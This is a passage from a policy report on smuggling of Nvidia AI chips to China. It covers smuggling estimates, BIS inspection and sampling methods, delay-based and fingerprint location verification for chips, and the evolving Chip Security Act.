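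Neither the resignation nor the return shows whether anyone at Nvidia knew of smuggling. Grunewald cites reports that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted Commerce officials after police in Singapore detained the Megaspeed executive, and that the Justice Department later took over the case. House Democrats have asked for records of any such contact. The order of events is not evidence that Nvidia caused the case to be transferred, and the Justice Department alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials in its statement on the investigation.

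### How many chips

Grunewald recalls that, before the scandal, Huang had spent years insisting there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling. Sun's guilty plea makes that position hard to defend, but the size of the trade remains very uncertain. The alleged diversions in the Earthmade and Super Micro cases come to more than $800 million, and any schemes prosecutors have not found would add to that total.

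CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate starts from publicly reported cases and must allow for unreported ones, which is largely a matter of judgement. Press reports also repeat one another, so several may describe the same shipment.

The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade to estimate that $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. That figure may be too high, because a contract does not prove delivery and sellers on a black market may exaggerate. It could also be too low if the reporters missed networks whose papers they did not see.

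*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz for the research group Epoch AI, compares the two countries' customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, $3.2 billion, if smugglers declared a false destination when leaving Malaysia and the true origin on arrival in China. The gap could also have innocent explanations, because customs offices may use different rules to record shipments that pass through a third country. The method would miss chips that smugglers declared as other goods in China or sent by another route.

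The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis. Nanos and colleagues wrote that the firm's data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips "ultimately ended up in China". The firm measures chips by the electricity they need. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted this to as many as 1.5 million chips, which assumes one kilowatt each. An H100 needs closer to 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, which would lower the count to about 1.1 million. The count would be lower still if many of the chips were Blackwells, the generation after the H100, because they use more power. SemiAnalysis published the details in an article for paying subscribers, so few outsiders can check them.

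The table converts the estimates into H100s, using Earthmade's price of $281,000 per server and assuming eight chips in each. Buyers in China probably paid more, which would mean they got fewer chips for the same money.

| Estimate | Period | Stated amount | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | Median 140,000 |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | $1 billion | 28,000 |
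| Juniewicz | 2024 and 2025, through Malaysia only | $3.2 billion | 91,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | Total up to late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 1.1 million |

The first three estimates are compatible. The Financial Times figure amounts to about 114,000 chips a year, close to the CNAS median, and Juniewicz covers only one route. The SemiAnalysis total equals nearly eight years of smuggling at the CNAS median, although the controls have existed for only four. The trade may have grown quickly after 2024, the CNAS estimate may be too low, or SemiAnalysis may have counted chips that the others would leave out, and all three explanations could be partly true. A figure of at least 100,000 chips a year seems reasonable for 2024 and 2025, but the evidence for a million in total is much weaker.

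### Who is watching

BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal 2025, less than the value of the servers Lui alone is accused of smuggling. It had fewer than 600 employees and only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. These officers check shipments of every kind of controlled product, including machine tools and aircraft parts, so AI chips take up only part of their time.

The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, about 2.4 times the 2025 budget. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap. They call the agency's technology outdated and conclude that private companies will have to do much of the checking.

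### Checks that people can carry out

Avellar and Grunewald compared methods that BIS could introduce within about a year. They rated a method's effectiveness as high if they thought it would be difficult to evade even for a well-funded organisation linked to a government, medium if a sophisticated smuggler could get around it, and low if a moderately resourced smuggler could. The ratings are their own judgements, not test results.

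| Check | In use already? | Effectiveness | Access to the owner's site or records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Partly | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Yes | High | Invasive |
| Video from fixed cameras | Partly | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Partly | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | No | High | Relatively invasive |
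| Enhanced customer checks | Yes | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of those customer checks | Partly | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing stated use with line of business | Partly | Low | Not invasive |

They also give a high rating to timing a chip's replies over a network, which depends on functions in the chip itself.

In document tracing, an auditor picks a random sample of chips and follows each one through invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs. This can show whether an American company sold directly to a forbidden customer. Tracing becomes much harder after the first foreign resale, because the auditor then needs records from companies that may refuse to provide them. Smugglers can also forge the records, as prosecutors say Lui did.

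In an on-site inspection, an inspector counts the chips and compares their serial numbers with a list. BIS often lacks a good list because export filings show what a company has received over the years, not what it has now, and ordinary record-keeping rules do not require an inventory. BIS already requires inventory logs and reports twice a year from data centres in its Validated End User programme, which lets approved sites receive chips without individual licences. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending those requirements to others.

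Their high rating is generous in light of the Super Micro case. Reading the label on a box does not confirm what is inside. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the identity of everyone they meet against names supplied in advance, look for altered labels and make sure the equipment works. A dummy server would fail the last test, but servers in a warehouse are normally switched off, and turning on even a few takes power, cooling and time.

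**Video.** Inspectors can check a site remotely by camera. The owner can install fixed cameras that sign their footage with a secret key, each within view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen. Alternatively, an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. These instructions make it harder to pass off a recording or AI-generated video as live. They do little to expose a convincing replica, since the auditor cannot touch the servers, only ask the employee to start one.

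Another weakness of all these inspections is that they can reveal that chips are missing from the address on the paperwork, but not where they went. Avellar and Grunewald illustrate this with nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on inspecting facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s.

**Random return requests.** BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would examine each chip and return it. Owners would have to produce the actual chip, so replicas would not help. BIS would first need a register of who owns which chip, as well as trained staff and secure storage at each office. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

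Meeting the deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but 48 hours may be too long. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a courier could bring a smuggled chip back in time. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established shipping company, but the courier could hand the chip to such a company after landing. Doing this repeatedly would be expensive and risky, and it would fail if the Chinese buyer did not cooperate. The requests would work best if they were frequent and the deadline was closer to 24 hours.

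### How large a sample

An inspector does not need to examine every chip. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia should have 10,000 chips and the owner has secretly sold 5 per cent of them. A chip chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of being present. The chance that a sample of n chips includes no missing ones is therefore about 0.95ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If 5 per cent of a data centre's chips are missing, an inspector needs a random sample of 59 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4, rounded up). A sample of 90 gives a 99 per cent chance. The size of the data centre makes little difference unless it is small. For a 95 per cent chance, the inspector needs to sample 57 chips if 50 of 1,000 are missing, and 45, almost half the total, if five of 100 are missing.

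BIS can also spread the inspections over time. If it asked the owner to present five randomly chosen chips each month, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of discovering the loss within a year.

This calculation assumes that a missing chip always fails the check. If replicas fool the inspector four times out of five, only 1 per cent of the chips in the data centre are detectably missing, and the required sample rises from 59 to 299. In the Super Micro case, $510 million is about a fifth of the $2.5 billion worth of servers ordered. If a fifth of the chips were gone, a random sample of 14 would have had a 95 per cent chance of including a missing one, so a few thorough checks would have been more useful than a superficial look at many servers.

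Honest owners sometimes lose track of chips too. If an owner cannot account for 0.5 per cent of its chips because of bad records or unreported repairs, a sample of 59 has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. BIS could treat a single missing chip as a reason to look further and open a case only after two. It would then need to sample 93 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the owner who sold 5 per cent, and the honest owner would have about an 8 per cent chance of being falsely accused.

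Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would be a small burden because data centres replace chips anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year, so a single round of 59 requests would more than double the number of chips staff have to remove. The burden would be small only if BIS spread its requests over many owners, and then it could easily miss a particular smuggler. If the 500 missing chips were among a million in a national register, 59 random requests would have only a 3 per cent chance of picking one. BIS would do better to concentrate its requests on owners it has reason to suspect.

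### Customer checks and private auditors

Stopping a sale to a smuggler is cheaper than looking for the chips afterwards. In an enhanced customer check, the seller of a high-risk order would find out who ultimately owns the buyer, who runs it and where the chips will go, and compare the names with government lists of restricted parties. Commercial services can search company records for hidden links. Avellar and Grunewald give this a medium rating because the services depend on the quality of their data, and a smuggler can set up a new company with no history to find. Comparing the buyer's stated purpose with its line of business is even weaker, since a shell company can describe itself as a cloud provider.

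A seller's own check also depends on the seller wanting to find problems. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors accredited by BIS review these checks, and say the auditors could also carry out many of the inspections. No such accreditation exists yet. The proposal would add inspectors without BIS having to hire them all, and outside auditors are less likely than the seller's own inspectors to be deceived by its sales staff.

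The main difficulty is keeping auditors independent. If the exporter or data centre chooses and pays the auditor, a lenient firm will get more business than a strict one. BIS could assign auditors, repeat a sample of their inspections and withdraw accreditation from any that missed obvious fraud. It would still need enough staff of its own to do this, including officers in the countries where the chips are supposed to be.

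## Checking where a chip is, 2024 to 2026

An inspector who visits a data centre learns where its chips are only on that day. Since 2024 researchers have been working on delay-based location verification, a check that BIS or a manufacturer could repeat every day without sending an inspector. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far the chip can be from the server.

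### From delay to distance

Brass and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, worked out how to apply the method to AI chips in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). In outline, one check goes like this:

1. The landmark generates a fresh random number, notes the time and sends the number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key, which the manufacturer stored inside it, and returns the signature.
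3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature with the matching public key.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time. The signature ties the reply to one chip, provided the key has never left that chip. The landmark can do all the timing, so the check doesn't have to rely on a clock that the chip's owner controls.

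Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. That is 200 km per millisecond (ms). The signal has to go out and come back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows for up to 100 km of distance. The round-trip time also includes the time the chip takes to sign and any waiting in routers along the way. These delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is.

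Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Singapore, where there is a landmark. A chip in a local data centre might reply in 3 ms, which puts it within 300 km, roughly the distance to Kuala Lumpur. BIS could accept any reply that takes less than 5 ms. If the company has secretly moved the chip to Hainan, the island province in southern China about 2,000 km away, the round trip takes at least 20 ms even along a perfectly straight fibre, and no change to the chip's software can shorten that. The company could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to receive the challenge, but that computer does not have the key. It would have to forward the challenge to Hainan and wait for the signature, which also takes at least 20 ms.

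### A distance, not a position

A chip that takes 20 ms to reply to a landmark in Singapore is not necessarily in China. It could be anywhere within 2,000 km, including Jakarta, Bangkok or Ho Chi Minh City, or in Singapore on a congested connection. Only a fast reply proves that a chip is near the landmark, so the method is better at confirming that chips are where they should be than at finding missing ones.

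Brass and Aarne illustrated this with real network measurements and a landmark in Osaka. A message from Tokyo took 4.665 ms one way, which would place a chip within 933 km of Osaka and therefore outside China. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 ms, which gives a maximum of 4,848 km, more than three times the actual distance of under 1,400 km. The test would still have been useful, because a company that had declared the Shanghai chip to be in Tokyo would have had to explain the slow reply.

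With several landmarks, a verifier can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. The overlap is often large, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. Brass and Aarne give the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. They also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

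An unsigned design note with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how to reduce these errors. The landmarks first measure the delays among themselves. Because their positions are known, these measurements show what distance a given delay usually represents. Each landmark then contacts the chip about 20 times and uses only the fastest reply. The note cites two experiments, neither involving AI chips, that located computers to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. This calibration makes the method less secure than relying only on the limit set by the speed of light, because it assumes that the owner's connection is no faster than a typical one.

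Satellite positioning is far more precise, with errors of about 3 to 100 metres, but data centres are metal-filled buildings that block the signals, and the chips have no antenna. More importantly, a satellite receiver calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust equipment the owner controls. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and Brass and Aarne cite researchers who faked them with equipment costing about $200. Methods based on nearby mobile phone masts or Wi-Fi networks have the same weakness. The design note suggests that authenticated signals from Galileo, the European satellite system, could supplement the timing check at data centres close to a border. The owner would have to install an antenna there.

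A verifier also cannot use timing to locate a chip that is switched off, in storage or on a ship. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check works only once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so diversion during shipping would go unnoticed at first. The owner must also let the landmarks' messages through the data centre's firewall, so the check cannot work at sites with no internet connection.

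The check also doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a processor in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The article's other objection, that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, is less convincing on technical grounds. Checking a million chips once a day means starting about 12 checks a second, which is a small load even if each check involves many messages. Following up the slow replies would be harder.

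### Landmarks and their cost

Brass and Aarne noted that finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world requires many landmarks and remains an unsolved problem if the owner is determined to mislead. Confirming that a chip is outside China or Russia is much easier, and they expected a few dozen landmarks worldwide to be enough. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few each because they are far from most restricted countries. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia would need one for each major city or subregion.

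They estimated, very tentatively, that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, 40 servers would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years, which fits their overall estimate of less than $1 million for several years. Avellar and Grunewald cite the same paper for much higher figures, up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even $2.5 million a year would pay to run more than 380 servers at the highest running cost in the 2024 estimate, so the two estimates evidently assume very different networks. Either network would be cheap compared with the hardware being tracked. At the price Earthmade paid, $12.5 million buys about 44 servers with eight H100s each.

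The chip may need no new parts. Brass and Aarne thought manufacturers could probably add the function through firmware, because recent Nvidia and AMD chips already have security modules that can hold keys. According to the design note, a graphics processor generally cannot manage a network connection by itself, so the server's ordinary processor would have to pass the messages on. That processor must be able to relay the chip's signatures but not produce them.

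According to Avellar and Grunewald, a rudimentary version already works on the H100, but they do not name its builder or give any measurements. The prototype shows that an H100 can answer a timed challenge, but without those details it is unclear how large the circle of possible locations would be for a chip in an ordinary data centre.

### What Nvidia has released

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software and demonstrated it privately. According to Free Malaysia Today's copy of the report, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), the software would locate a chip by timing its communication with servers run by Nvidia. An Nvidia official said it would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services. Deccan Chronicle's copy, *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*,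 adds that Nvidia would offer the feature first on Blackwell chips, which have better attestation functions than the Hopper and Ampere generations, and was studying options for those older chips.

Nvidia presented the software mainly as a way for data centres to monitor temperature, power use and faults. Customers would choose whether to install it, and it would send data to Nvidia but could not change anything on the chip. Nvidia also said that its chips contain no tracking hardware or kill switches, a point that became important in the dispute over legislation.

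The company has since released the product as Fleet Intelligence, free to owners and operators of its data-centre chips. Once a day, or on request, it uses attestation to confirm that a chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered. Nvidia offers this check on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but not on Hopper chips, which include the H100, H20 and H200. Its description of the released service does not mention timing replies to establish location. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* tells customers to sort their machines into "compute zones" by place, and a new machine stays unassigned until they do. The service does store a location, since the *Fleet Intelligence* release notes record that version 1.9 renamed a data field from "geoLocation" to "location", but the entry does not explain where the information comes from.

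Nvidia has therefore deployed one of the two parts of a location check, a regular signed message from each newer chip, but it has published no results for the other part, the timing. A voluntary service would in any case do little against smugglers. Rajaraman and colleagues note that the data centre's operator runs the software and can disable or remove it. A buyer in Shenzhen would not install it, though an owner who wants to prove that its chips are in Malaysia might find it useful.

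### Identifying a chip without a key

A stolen key would defeat the timing check. If someone extracted the key from the chip in Hainan and copied it to a cheap computer in Singapore, that computer would reply within 3 ms and the landmark would accept it. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its security functions to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. In May 2026, they proposed identifying each chip by the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves in it.

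Their program makes the many small processing units inside a GPU race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it finds there, which shows its place in the order. Small differences in the silicon affect the order, so each chip produces its own pattern. A starting number, or seed, determines which part of each unit joins each round and how long it waits. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its patterns for many seeds. A verifier would later send one of these seeds and compare the chip's pattern with the recorded one. The verifier would use each seed only once, so that the owner could not replay an old answer.

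Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, 480 runs in all. They used eight of each ten runs as the manufacturer's record and tried to match the remaining two to the right chip. They identified the chip correctly from a single run 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, accuracy rose to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100 per cent.

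This is good evidence that H200s differ measurably, but the method is still far from able to verify location. Picking one chip out of 24 is much easier than distinguishing hundreds of thousands. Tee and Happel had not established whether the patterns stay the same after a chip has been shipped, restarted or run at a different temperature. Daily checks for five years would also require 1,825 seeds per chip, which would take the manufacturer nearly 12 hours to record at eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run.

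The running time is a worse problem when a verifier combines the fingerprint with timing, because one run takes 2.9 seconds, long enough for a signal to travel 290,000 km through fibre and return.

 

An owner who made the program run 0.7 per cent faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, would gain 20 ms, enough to hide a move from Singapore to Hainan. Tee and Happel recognise the danger of faster or simulated runs and suggest developing several fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker could not prepare for all of them.

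### Tying operation to a local signal

Two further designs, both with contributors from Texas A&M University, would stop a chip from working if it failed the check. PowerCATS, which Heinrich-Barna and colleagues published in 2026, sends the timed challenge over the power line. A chip that fails overwrites a key it needs to start, so it can never start again. Rajaraman and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PowerCATS, object that noise on power lines makes precise timing difficult and that the published results come from a formula that assumes messages never queue.

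Their own design, 5G CATS, dates from November 2026 and uses a mobile network instead of the power line. The manufacturer would put a 5G radio, a security circuit and a switch in the same package as the GPU. Each approved data centre would have a private 5G cell, run by a licensed carrier rather than the chips' owner. The verifier sends a challenge through this cell at an unpredictable moment, and the chip includes the cell's identity in its protected reply. The verifier checks that identity against the carrier's records, so a smuggler could not simply set up a false cell in China. If everything matches and the reply is fast enough, the chip receives a short "execution lease" to keep working. This resembles offline licensing, except that the chip must pass a location check for every renewal.

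The verifier has to choose a time limit that chips in the right place can meet. Rajaraman and colleagues set it so that 99.9 per cent of legitimate replies pass. A smuggler can then exploit the gap between this limit and the fastest legitimate reply by sending the messages through a fibre to the approved cell:

distance a smuggler can hide = 100 km/ms × (time limit − fastest legitimate reply)

The test simulated a single chip 300 metres from the base station, with no other traffic, in 20 versions of the cell with 1,000 checks each. Ordinary 5G performed badly because a device must wait its turn to transmit, and the wait varies greatly. A low-latency form of 5G, which gives devices more frequent turns, reduced the variation to less than a tenth of that in ordinary 5G.

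| Simulated result | Ordinary 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| Median round trip | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Time limit | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Gap between limit and fastest reply | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Estimated distance a smuggler can hide | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Distance from which every relayed reply fails | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The two distances for ordinary 5G differ so much because the estimate depends on the two fastest replies out of 20,000. With 5G CATS, replies relayed from 150 km away failed 27 per cent of the time, and those from 250 km away failed 99 per cent. A chip moved from Singapore to Hainan would fail every check.

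Rajaraman and colleagues also showed why a permanent lock is a bad idea. If one legitimate reply in 1,000 is too slow, a chip has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in 1,000 checks. When they replayed the simulated 5G CATS replies under the PowerCATS rule, 11 of the 20 correctly located chips locked themselves permanently. With leases, none stopped for longer than one check. The verifier would instead flag a chip that failed nine or more of its last 1,000 checks. This rule flagged none of the correctly located chips and all 20 chips relayed from 100 km away, although half of those took at least 374 checks to flag.

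Nobody has built the system. The simulator lacked two of the features that make low-latency 5G fast, which probably made the results worse, but it modeled an empty cell with one chip in clear view, which probably made them better. Rajaraman and colleagues have not simulated the comparison with the carrier's records or a cell that serves thousands of chips. If the carrier used longer transmission slots, a smuggler could hide up to 973 km of distance. The design also depends on a carrier in Malaysia or Singapore keeping truthful records for an American regulator, and it cannot help with chips already sold, because they have no radio.

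The mechanisms prove different things:

| Mechanism | Identity | Place | Permission to run | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | Yes, while the key is secret | Maximum distance from a landmark | No | Tests on other computers; H100 prototype without published figures |
| Fleet Intelligence | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | No published timing check | No | In commercial use |
| GPU fingerprinting | Yes, without a key | Only if combined with timing | No | 24 H200s |
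| PowerCATS | Yes, while the key is secret | Maximum distance | Yes, with permanent loss after a failure | Formula |
| 5G CATS | Yes, while the key is secret | Closeness to an approved cell | Yes, through short leases | Simulation |

### Ways to cheat

**Altered timing.** An owner can easily slow a chip's replies. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study in which added delays shifted a computer's estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of going undetected. Such delays can mislead a verifier who tries to pinpoint the chip, but they don't defeat a rule that the reply must arrive within 5 ms, because any delay makes the chip more likely to fail.

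Speeding up replies is harder. An owner can rent a private fibre line that avoids congested public routes. Brass and Aarne estimated that a line from Kaliningrad, in Russia, to Gdansk, about 100 km away in Poland, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Such a line could mislead a verifier who relies on typical internet delays, but light travels no faster in private fibre than in public fibre. Signals on a radio or laser link could travel at close to the speed of light in a vacuum. That would cut the round trip from Hainan to Singapore to about 13 ms, which is still far over the limit. By contrast, the distance from Kaliningrad to Gdansk adds only 1 ms even in ordinary fibre.

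A verifier could allow for any faster link by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. But the circles would then be 50% larger, and Brass and Aarne's trials with real measurements suggested that more than half of correctly located chips might fail to prove where they were. More landmarks near borders would help. So would a register of each chip's declared address, because a smuggler would then have to obtain chips declared to be close to their actual destination.

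**Compromised landmarks.** Someone who takes over a landmark can make it report false times. In one study that Brass and Aarne cite, controlling a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 km. The proposed remedies are to keep landmarks out of restricted countries, remove unnecessary software from them, and combine their results in a way that tolerates some false reports.

**Extracted keys** are the most serious weakness, because a copied key can make the check pass when the chip has been moved, whereas a missing response would raise suspicion. Getting a key out of a chip may take laboratory equipment such as a focused ion beam, although, as with operating licences, exploiting a software flaw common to all the chips would be cheaper. Fingerprinting might eventually solve the problem. Until then, the check depends on the kind of tamper protection that O'Gara and colleagues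 consider essential and still in need of research. 5G CATS also depends on it, because its designers assume that nobody can open the package without destroying its security.

### Whether an imperfect check deters smuggling

Brass and Aarne compare their method to a spam filter, which is worth having even though skilled senders get past it. They expect the method to deter companies that fear being caught and to raise costs for others. Rajaraman and colleagues report that a September 2026 assessment by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, put such checks together with physical inspection among the most feasible options.

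The Super Micro case partly supports this view. A dummy server has no key and cannot answer a challenge, so the alleged method of deceiving inspectors would not have worked against a timing check. At Earthmade's price, the $510 million in servers that prosecutors say went to China would contain about 14,500 chips. To pass the check, the smugglers would have had to extract and copy each chip's key, or find a flaw common to all the chips.

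They could also, much more easily, have left the chips disconnected from the landmarks and said that the servers were still in storage. A chip in China works just as well if it never responds to a challenge. Deterrence therefore depends mostly on what BIS and the seller do when chips don't respond. If the seller had to stop deliveries until the first servers had responded from their declared address, a scheme that relied on repeated orders would obtain weeks' worth of chips instead of two years' worth. A shell company set up for a single large order would be unaffected, because it would have disappeared before the first check was due.

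For new chips going to places such as Singapore and Malaysia, far from China's borders, the check is probably worth its modest cost even if some smugglers evade it. O'Gara and colleagues argue that the check, like operating licences, could also reduce the pressure to extend the controls to third countries. That depends on how much officials trust a fast reply, and nobody has published a test in which a hostile owner tried to fake one from a modern AI chip.

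## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over back doors

In May 2025, members of Congress proposed making location checks compulsory, before any chip company had said publicly that it could carry them out. Their bill, the Chip Security Act, has since become much less specific about technology. By 9 December 2026 it was part of the annual defence bill and close to a final vote. Meanwhile, China has alleged that American chips may contain back doors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to enter or control a device. Nvidia denies this and argues that Congress should never require back doors.

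### From a location tracker to a choice of checks

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first Senate version of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 8 May 2025. It would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every chip or computer in 3A090, 4A090 and two related entries before anyone exported it or transferred it abroad. Licence holders would have had to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

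Cotton's bill also gave the Secretary a year to study stronger mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. A kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, fits that description. The Secretary would then have had two years to make any suitable mechanisms compulsory. The bill could therefore have led to a kill switch requirement within about three years, though it did not itself mandate one.

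Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the House version the same month. His seven original cosponsors included Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The House drafters soon narrowed the bill. One aim of the later study had been to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorised use, but U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), marked up in July, changed this to detecting diversion. An amendment dated 29 August, U.S. House (2025), extended the deadline for location verification from 180 days to a year.

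The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance reported a 42–0 vote, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. Prosecutors had announced the Super Micro charges a week earlier, which made the bill more urgent. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Brian Mast said that anyone exporting advanced chips needed confidence that the chips would not reach the Chinese military.

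In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The table compares it with the two earlier texts. The March wording comes from *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise but quotes the relevant passages.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
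|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has been diverted | Same as March |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| How far it applies | Feasible and appropriate techniques | The same, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, if consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations |
| Reporting problems to BIS | Compulsory | Compulsory | The final rule "may include" it |
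| Stronger mechanisms later | Secretary must require any found appropriate | Secretary may require them | Secretary may require them |

Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. The association's published objection cannot have been the cause, because it dates from March 2026 and the August 2025 amendment already allowed a year. Earlier private lobbying may have contributed.

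### What the June 2026 text would require

The details below come from Huizenga's June text, which the negotiators of the final defence bill could change. The text covers products in 3A090, 4A090 and the related ".z" entries, along with equivalent items, if the maker designs or markets them for data centres. An A100 would therefore need a security mechanism, but an RTX 4090, a gaming card with a higher TPP, would not. The text excludes ordinary processors and network switches. The H20 falls outside 3A090, so the Secretary would have to decide whether it was "substantially similar" to a covered chip.

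A "chip security mechanism" can be any of the following:

- regular on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- regular statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips or from another body the Secretary considers reliable
- timed messages between the chip and a landmark server, the method described in the previous section
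- anything else that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that the chip has not been diverted

The U.S. House text uses "attestations" to mean statements made by people at a company, whereas the attestation described earlier is a signed message from a chip. The company statements are reliable only if the company is honest and its staff know the truth. The text partly addresses this by requiring the American company to operate, repair and dispose of the chips itself. A cloud provider running its own data center in Malaysia could meet that condition, but a dealer that had sold the servers could not.

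If the bill became law in mid-December 2026, the Secretary would owe Congress a report on possible mechanisms by mid-July 2027, draft regulations by mid-September and a final rule by mid-December. The Secretary would first report on stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028 and could take until the end of 2030 to require them. Rehman considers this far too slow given the pace of AI development. He also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, since an owner who knows the date can bring chips back in time to be counted. The Secretary could require random audits in the regulations without any change to the bill.

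The department could require different mechanisms in different regions, keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it, and demand the information it needs from anyone involved in selling the chips. The record would be optional, but Rehman thinks it should be compulsory. The limits of inspection support that view, since an auditor needs an accurate list to compare with the chips found. The Secretary could also waive any requirement, but only after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that other export control powers have not dealt with competing foreign chips. Congress would receive 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

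The text has two gaps. First, it exempts chips inside the United States. A dealer in California could buy servers for a supposed American customer and secretly export them, and the chips would have a built-in mechanism only if the manufacturer put it in everything it sold. Second, the test is whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", which includes China, so it would reveal little about an H200 that BIS had licensed to a company in Shanghai and that later went to a military laboratory in the same city.

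A small staff would have to run the system. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the March version would cost BIS $12 million from 2026 to 2031, enough for ten employees. If a million chips abroad each underwent a daily check and one in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, such as a network fault, there would be 1,000 alerts a day, or 100 per employee, in addition to the work of writing regulations and examining licences. The June text lets the Secretary give owners time to make repairs before reporting a failure, which would remove many of these alerts.

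The Congressional Budget Office also estimated that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, but this covers only the duty to supply information. The estimate leaves out what Nvidia or AMD would spend on the mechanisms themselves, because the office did not count conditions on export licences as mandates, given that BIS does not presume approval of applications for these chips.

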